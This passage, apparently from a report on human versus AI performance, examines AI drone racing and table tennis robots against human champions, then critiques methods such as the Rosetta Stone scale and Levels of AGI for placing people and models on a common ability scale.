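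A specialised system has done better over a whole season. Scoreline.ai, which sells advice to fantasy players, built a model that finished 67,829th in 2025–26, in about the top 0.5%. It beat its creator, who has played for more than 15 years, but finished nearly 67,000 places below the top 1,000.

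## Physical skill: robots and drones against trained humans

An AI system can compete at forecasting, debate or Go without a body. In a race or a rally it needs one, and its designers choose its speed, strength and eyesight. A win can therefore come from better decisions, better equipment or both.

### Drone racing

In drone racing, the AI and the human compete with nearly the same hardware, because both fly drones. Human pilots stay beside the course and fly by remote control, wearing a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera.

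In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an AI system called Swift against three human champions. Swift learned in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, given mainly for progress towards the next gate. Its developers used recordings from the real track to make the simulation more realistic. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the human pilots had a week to practise. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates.

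Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta, who had twice won another international title; and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, then three-time Swiss champion. Its 15 wins in 25 races give a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 79% for its chance of winning, so it may have been no better than the pilots overall, but it recorded the fastest race time by half a second. It lost two races by being slower and eight by hitting a gate or the opponent's drone.

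Later contests have gone both ways.

| Contest | Human side | AI's sensors during the race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, 2023 | Three champions | On the drone | AI won 15 of 25 races |
| Abu Dhabi, 2025 | Three champions | On the drone | AI won |
| Technology Innovation Institute, 2025 | Professional pilots | On the drone | Human won |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | World champion Minchan Kim | On the drone | Human won 5–4 |
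| University of Zurich and Google DeepMind, 2026 | Five-time Swiss champion | Motion capture | AI came first in all 9 races |

A team from Delft University of Technology won in Abu Dhabi in 2025, according to Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot*. Madhyamam reports that every team used a standard drone with one forward-facing camera, a motion sensor and an onboard computer.

In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) raced an AI drone against human pilots in an arena with no tracking equipment. They put lead-filled dummies of the AI's computer and camera on the pilots' drones so that both sides carried the same weight. They describe their system as a match for professional pilots, which seems generous, since its best lap took 5.60 seconds, 11% longer than the human's 5.04, and the human won head to head.

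The same institute's racing team reached the January 2026 final against Kim. Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that Kim often let the AI take an early lead and waited for it to crash. With the score at 4–4, the AI's drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Nine heats are weak evidence of which side is better, since the AI's four wins are compatible with a chance of winning each heat anywhere from 14% to 79%.

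The one-sided result at the bottom of the table comes from *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026). Swift had flown as if it were alone on the track, which helps explain its collisions. The newer system trained against earlier versions of itself and other AI pilots, so it learned to overtake and keep its distance. It then beat Schaepper in five duels. He also flew four races against three of its drones, and one of the drones won each time.

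Schaepper finished all ten of his solo runs, but in the duels he covered only 53% of the race on average before crashing. Geles and colleagues think he took more risks when he was behind. He also saw only what was in front of his drone's camera, while the AI received the exact position and speed of every drone from motion capture, a system of cameras around the room.

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that an AI with the advantage of motion capture beat the times of the same three champions who later raced Swift. Kaufmann and colleagues call such comparisons unfair. Even so, the results suggest that working out the drone's position from a shaky onboard camera is still hard for AI, while flying the drone no longer is. But the contests used different tracks, drones and pilots, so sensing may not explain the whole difference.

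### Table tennis

Table tennis requires both the human and the robot to move. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports that a Google DeepMind robot won 45% of its matches against human players. The robot beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against advanced ones. Its opponents had to use an unfamiliar paddle and follow special serving rules.

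Sony AI's robot, Ace, plays table tennis under nearly normal rules. In April 2025, Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues tested it against five "elite" players, who had trained intensively for more than ten years, and two professionals from the Japanese league (*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, 2026). Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals, winning one of the seven games.

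Several things were different for the robot:

- Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, to within about 3 millimetres. Three more camera systems measure its spin by watching the printed logo turn.
- Ace serves with one arm, from a cup on its racket holder that an automatic feeder refills. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, justify this by a rule that lets referees allow one-handed serves for players with a disability.
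- For safety, players may not enter the robot's side of the court, and the two sides never change ends.

The players chose their own rackets, and licensed umpires judged the matches. A game ended when one side reached 11 points, even at 11–10, as in the Japanese league.

Ace beat its first professional in December 2025. Between February and April 2026, it won 17 of 24 best-of-three matches against eight other professionals, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

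| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5th (women) | 2 of 2 |
| Kihara | 13th (women) | 3 of 3 |
| Shiomi | 32nd (women) | 5 of 6 |
| Nagao | 195th (women) | 3 of 3 |
| Ryuzaki | 99th (men) | 1 of 3 |
| Okano | 179th (men) | 2 of 2 |
| Igarashi | 211th (men) | 1 of 2 |
| Ono | 296th (men) | 0 of 3 |

Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and 4 of 10 against men. After losing to Ace, Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic team silver medals, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Her guess about the women's ranking is plausible, although Ace had not played anyone who was in the women's top 25 at the time. Her guess about the men's ranking looks too high, since Ace lost most of its matches against men whose best rankings were between 99th and 296th.

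Mukai and colleagues report that Ace beat eight of nine professionals, while Sony AI reports seven of eight. Shiomi played in two sessions, so the first count may include her twice.

Fourteen of the 24 matches were internal tests without external umpires. Ace won 10 of those 14 and 7 of the other 10, so its win rate was about the same in both groups.

A bigger doubt is how well Ace would do against people who know it. All eight professionals started with no experience of the robot. DeepMind's robot always won the first game against beginners and intermediate players, and its developers suspected that people needed time to get used to it. Ryuzaki's results fit this explanation, since he lost his first match in Sony AI's list 11–3, 11–2 and won the next two, but Shiomi won one of four matches in February and neither of two in March. Hirano found Ace hard to read because it shows no emotion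 and stops before it hits the ball. A professional who could study Ace for months, as Shin Jin-seo studied KataGo, might find weaknesses that these players had no time to look for.

### From sport to manual work

Dürr and colleagues suggest that similar techniques could help in manufacturing and service robotics. There is some evidence that these systems can handle variation within their own task. Bounces off the net are rare and hard to simulate, but when a ball clipped the net, Ace began to change its movement 49 milliseconds later. Bosello and colleagues needed only 80 hand-labelled images to start training their drone to recognise the gates in a new arena.

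Adapting to a new arena is still much easier than switching from table tennis to washing dishes. Four features make these sports unusually well suited to current methods.

Drone racing and table tennis involve physics simple enough to simulate. A table tennis ball has a known size and weight, and a few equations describe its flight and bounce. Geles and colleagues could therefore give their drone pilot 200 million steps of simulated practice in about 27 hours on one graphics card, and the table tennis robot Ace also learned to rally in simulation. Wet shirts and half-stripped cables are much harder to simulate, and each one is different.

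Success is also quick and easy to measure. Ace trained on single shots, and within moments the ball had either landed on the table or missed. A robot cleaning a kitchen may put something in the wrong place and get no sign of the mistake for half an hour, and someone has to define what counts as clean.

Cameras around a court also have a clear view of the ball nearly all the time, whereas a hand that reaches into a cupboard or holds a screw often hides the object it is working on.

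Finally, racket sports and drone racing involve little physical contact. A racket meets the ball for an instant, and a racing drone should touch nothing. Most manual work consists of contact, such as gripping, pushing and twisting with the right force, and people do much of this by feel.

The household results are consistent with this explanation. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. Their chart compares this with a human score of 100%, which they assumed without measuring it because people routinely do these tasks. People sometimes fail at them, so the true figure is presumably a little lower. The difference hardly matters while robots score 12%, but it would matter a great deal if they scored 95%.

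The household score of 100% for ordinary people also doesn't measure skilled work, because it includes no results from tradespeople or surgeons. The racing and table tennis studies did not test any either. Researchers could, for example, give a robot and professional tilers identical bathrooms, plans and materials, then record the time, waste and damage. Inspectors could count the defects without knowing who did the work. Surgery would be harder to compare because the result that matters is the patient's health months later.

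### Making the bodies equal

Some physical differences are easy to remove. Lead weights made the drones equally heavy. Ace's designers aimed for a racket speed of 20 metres per second, about that of an elite player's smash, and reached 22. In the 2026 matches, Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not produce their most extreme spin.

Reaction time is harder to match fairly. Swift responded to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 3.6 metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. Researchers could delay the machine's responses, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their AI persuader, but a delay alone can be unfair to the machine. In table tennis, the ball often takes less than a quarter of a second to reach the other player, so people start predicting the shot from their opponent's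 movements. The version of Ace that Dürr and colleagues describe plans its rallies from the ball and its own joints, without tracking the opponent's body. With a human delay, it would lack the information that people use to make up for their slower reactions.

Sensing has the same problem. Swift measured its own acceleration with a motion sensor, while the pilots, standing beside the track, could not feel their drones accelerate. But the pilots' cameras refreshed 120 times a second and Swift's only 30. Nobody knows how to weigh these advantages against each other, so matching the sensors is safer than assuming the differences cancel out.

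Robots don't get tired, which gives them an advantage, especially over a long day. On 25 March 2026, Ace played eight matches against three professionals, none of whom played more than three. But people are better at recovering from accidents. A human pilot whose drone still works after a crash can fly on, which Swift had never learned to do. A researcher on the losing team in Abu Dhabi said this was the difference between her drone and Kim.

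### The controller or the whole machine

How much of this needs correcting depends on what the contest is meant to compare. On one view, it should compare the controllers (the human brain and the AI software), because otherwise the result is trivial. A ball launcher can serve faster than any champion, but that doesn't make it better at table tennis. The objection to motion capture rests on this view. Drone racing suits this kind of comparison well because a person and a program can fly identical drones. Ace has not been tested this way, because no human has played by operating its arm.

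The other view is that a body is part of being good at a sport. Officials do not deduct points from a tall player for having a longer reach, and a factory that buys a robot gets its motors and cameras along with its software. The ball launcher is a weak objection to this view because it cannot play a rally, whereas Ace has to win whole matches under rules that limit everyone's equipment. But if the nine cameras count as part of Ace, the comparison should also include the cost of installing them and the fact that Ace cannot play without them. By this standard, Hirano is still the better all-round player, since she can play in any sports hall without special equipment being installed first.

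The wins by Ace, Sony AI's robot, are good evidence that a machine can beat professional table tennis players on a court built for it, but weaker evidence about its software. Between the 2025 and 2026 matches, Sony AI enlarged and retrained the neural networks, but it also removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot, fitted stronger motors and made the ball tracking faster. Sony AI gives most of the credit to the retraining. Running the new software on the old robot, against players of the same standard, would show whether that is right.

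## Placing humans and models on one scale

Go handicaps, win-or-tie rates and donated pennies are different units, so a model's lead in one field cannot be compared with its lead in another. Several research groups have tried to build a common scale for people and models. They have to decide how to convert scores between tests and which people to use as reference points.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

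Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale for models alone. A benchmark score depends on how able the model is and how hard the benchmark is, so they estimate both at once from a large table of results. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

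The table held 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. Only differences between values matter, because adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test, to zero. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

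### Entering groups of people as models

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) adds people to the table by treating each group of people as another model. A group's ability is the value that best fits the scores earlier studies reported for that kind of person.

| Group | Estimated ability | Scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
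| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 2.81 | Model results |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the database at the time. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 where GPT-5 scores 50%, these values predict 54% for the committee (a pooled expert score) and 85% for a top performer.

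The lab then drew a straight line through the abilities of the best models. It estimated that models passed average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025. They would pass top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

One reader objected that these claims can't be true, since average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that leading models had outscored real experts who answered the same closed-ended questions in limited time, and that it was not claiming models could replace anyone. This is a reasonable defence of the GPQA comparison, but it does not apply to the MMLU and PRBench figures, which are not scores of experts who took those tests.

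### Why the October 2027 date is fragile

The top level rests on two scores. One comes from a three-time Olympiad gold medallist who took a mathematics test, and the other from the top player on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Solving the equation for ability shows how much depends on each of them:

C = D_b + (1/α_b) × ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the group's score. With a slope of 1, raising s from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 units to the estimate, but raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The lab's dates imply that models gain about 0.82 units a year (from 2.54 to 4.53 in 29 months). If both top performers had scored 95% instead of 90%, on tests with a slope of 1, the crossing would come about eleven months later. A few careless slips or faulty answer keys could account for those five points. The lab acknowledges that its interval leaves out the uncertainty about the top level.

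The trend is uncertain too. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found, the same gap would take 3.6 years to close instead of 2.4, moving the crossing to around the end of 2028. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the lab dropped some benchmarks and set its zero point at a different test. Progress has also sped up, and Ho and colleagues estimate the rate since April 2024 at 0.69 units a year.

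The choice of benchmarks matters even more. The lab removed 8 of the 38, including the ARC-AGI puzzles and several common-sense tests, because they are easy for people and were hard for models. Including them made average humans rank above domain experts. The scale estimates difficulty from the models' scores, so a group gets a lot of credit for solving puzzles that most models fail, even if almost everyone can solve them.

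To check whether missing data caused the problem, the lab filled some of the gaps. Wherever average humans had scored above 90%, it assumed that generalists and experts would score 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average humans, but average humans still ranked higher than they should. The lab suspects that the remaining error arises because scores for average humans on hard tests are missing. More data would probably help, but it could not make a single scale fit every pattern of scores.

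### Whether one number is enough

Suppose a person scores 95% on visual puzzles and 30% on a science exam, while a model scores 30% on the puzzles and 90% on the exam. In the equation, a score is above 50% exactly when ability exceeds difficulty. The person's scores therefore imply that the exam is harder than the puzzles, and the model's scores imply the opposite, so no set of abilities, difficulties and positive slopes can fit both.

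The order in which people find tasks difficult is often reversed for models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points out that we can safely assume a person who solves a PhD-level chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question about time or space. Models often solve the chemistry problem but get the common-sense question wrong.

The best argument for a single number is that it predicts well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explain about 81% of the variation on average. Their ability estimates also explain 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. They accept that no model's abilities really reduce to one value, and they cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second pattern in the same kind of data, strong coding together with weak vision and mathematics,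 which he named "Claudiness".

All of this evidence concerns models, which companies train in similar ways on similar text, so it does not show that the same number ranks people correctly. Romero and colleagues argue that people and models share an order of difficulty to some extent, and cite experiments with addition and anagrams in which success falls as the problems get harder. But each experiment varied difficulty within one kind of task, and long sums are harder than short ones for nearly everyone. The reversals appear between different kinds of task, such as puzzles and exams.

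*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether the unevenness of AI's abilities is a fundamental property or an artifact of comparing AI with people. People would also look uneven if they were compared with calculators, since people recognise faces easily but can hardly multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

Scoring each person or model on several abilities removes the contradiction. A version of the scale from late August 2026 has four abilities, and people and models rank differently on each. The best models are above every human group in scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists at long computer tasks, and below experts at abstract puzzles. If the trend continues, the best models will match top human performers on the puzzles in mid-2028.

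Estimating four abilities also takes far more data than anyone has collected. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs settled on the same four abilities only with extra assumptions. One is that experts are at least as good as less expert groups at every skill, so this version can't rank average humans above experts. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

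### Calibrating to the whole human population

Romero and colleagues want a scale that does not depend on whichever people happened to take a test. Their reference group is everyone alive. The method has four steps:

1. Collect questions for which researchers have published human success rates. The sources include the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests.
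2. Have a language model rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities, from level 0 to level 5 or above.
3. Give language models the question, a description of the people who answered it and the share who got it right. Ask them to estimate the share of the world's population that would get it right, allowing for age, schooling, language and so on.
4. Convert that share, p, into a level of difficulty, L = −log_B(p).

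With a base B of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and one in 100,000 at level 5. A model's level then indicates how rare a person with the same ability would be. This makes the scale attractive for elite comparisons, because it can distinguish between ability levels whose percentiles all round to 99.

The third step is the weak point. Romero and colleagues tested it by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking for the success rate in the full sample. On ICAR, the average error was only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, it was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so by that measure the models made the figures worse. The models' estimates for the whole world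 are even harder to trust, because nobody has tested a random sample of humanity to compare them with.

The results also suggest that a base of 10 does not suit every ability. The last column below applies the formula to the estimated bases.

| Ability | Estimated base | People who would succeed at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (the size of the task) | 32 | 1 in 34 million |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.4 million |
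| Metacognition (knowing what one knows) | 6.7 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,500 |

So a model at level 5 in knowledge would be far less exceptional than one at level 5 in attention. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base is close to 1, so people found the questions rated as more demanding hardly any harder. After putting the abilities on a common scale, Romero and colleagues conclude that, relative to humans, current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

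These figures provide little information about elite experts. Easy questions far outnumber hard ones in the data, so the upper levels depend on few examples. The ratings also stop at level 5, which about 80,000 people alive today would reach even with a base of 10. Picking out one person in 8 billion would require a level of 9.9.

### A profile of ten abilities

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a profile for each system rather than a single number. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, the profile shows what percentage of a representative sample of adults the system outperforms.

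So far this is only a plan, and the published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five abilities.

A representative sample is poorly suited to measuring elite ability. If an elite expert is one person in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 adults has about a 1% chance of including one. The 99th percentile of that sample is roughly its tenth-best member, who may be far less skilled than a professional. Burnell and colleagues recognise that no practical sample would capture the full range of human ability, and they call for further scrutiny of any system that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten faculties.

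In another respect, the profile sets a higher standard than any person could meet. If the ten faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. They are surely correlated, so the true share is higher, but it must still be well below half. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would be more broadly able than anyone in the sample, but in each field it could still lose to a specialist.

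### Percentiles of skilled adults

An older DeepMind proposal, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), uses a stricter comparison group. It ranks systems against adults who already have the relevant skill, so it compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The paper describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists all the levels.

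| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system can earn a level in one narrow task or in general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces Morris and colleagues' examples of narrow Level 4 systems, Deep Blue and AlphaGo. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as general but only Emerging, because it was competent at some tasks but less than competent at most.

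Nearly all elite performers in this kind of ranking fall between the thresholds for Levels 4 and 5. If a million people have a skill and their ability is normally distributed, the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of the million is expected to be about 4.9 above it. More than half of the distance from an average practitioner to the champion therefore lies above the 99th percentile. A system that only matches the 10,000th-best person and one that narrowly loses to the champion would both be Level 4.

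The general levels are also lenient because a system only has to reach the standard on most cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the framework treats systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. They propose five levels of generality instead.

### When the weakest field decides

Some definitions of AGI require a system to beat experts at everything, for example by outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) formalizes this idea with a formula that scores a system by its worst result within each family of tests. The system reaches a level only if it passes the threshold in every family.

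*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and combines performance across ten domains into a score from 0% to 100%. A single score can hide a serious weakness. This one also cannot measure elite performance, because a system that matches a well-educated adult in every domain already scores 100%.

Consider an invented system that outperforms 99.5% of skilled people in nine equally important fields and only 20% of them in a tenth.

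| Definition | Verdict on the invented system |
|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* (most tasks) | Level 4, Exceptional |
| *A Definition of AGI*, if domains count equally | At least 90% |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every field | Fails |

Improving the nine strong fields would not change the last verdict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that an "all tasks" definition of AGI is coherent even when abilities are uneven, but warns that progress towards it is hard to judge. A system that exceeds people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

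The rule also has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose the years in which AI passes the standard in each of GDPval's 44 occupations are normally distributed around 2030, with a standard deviation of five years (invented figures). AI would then pass in half of the occupations by 2030, and would be expected to pass in the last one in 2041, about 2.2 standard deviations later. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every occupation and still differ by eleven years on the arrival of AGI, because one requires most occupations and the other requires all of them. The October 2027 projection, which concerns an overall level on technical benchmarks, is compatible with a much later date for surpassing experts in every field.

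Proving that a system had met an "every occupation" standard would also be difficult. A system that was good enough in all 44 occupations, but had a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck, would pass all of them only about 10% of the time (0.95⁴⁴). Testers could allow for this by repeating the failed tests, but they would have to recruit more professionals.

Because the result depends so heavily on the weakest field, the choice of fields matters more than the percentile. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements for AGI. Margondai and colleagues cite a 12% success rate for robots on household tasks, which would be enough to fail a definition that included housework, however well the system did in mathematics.
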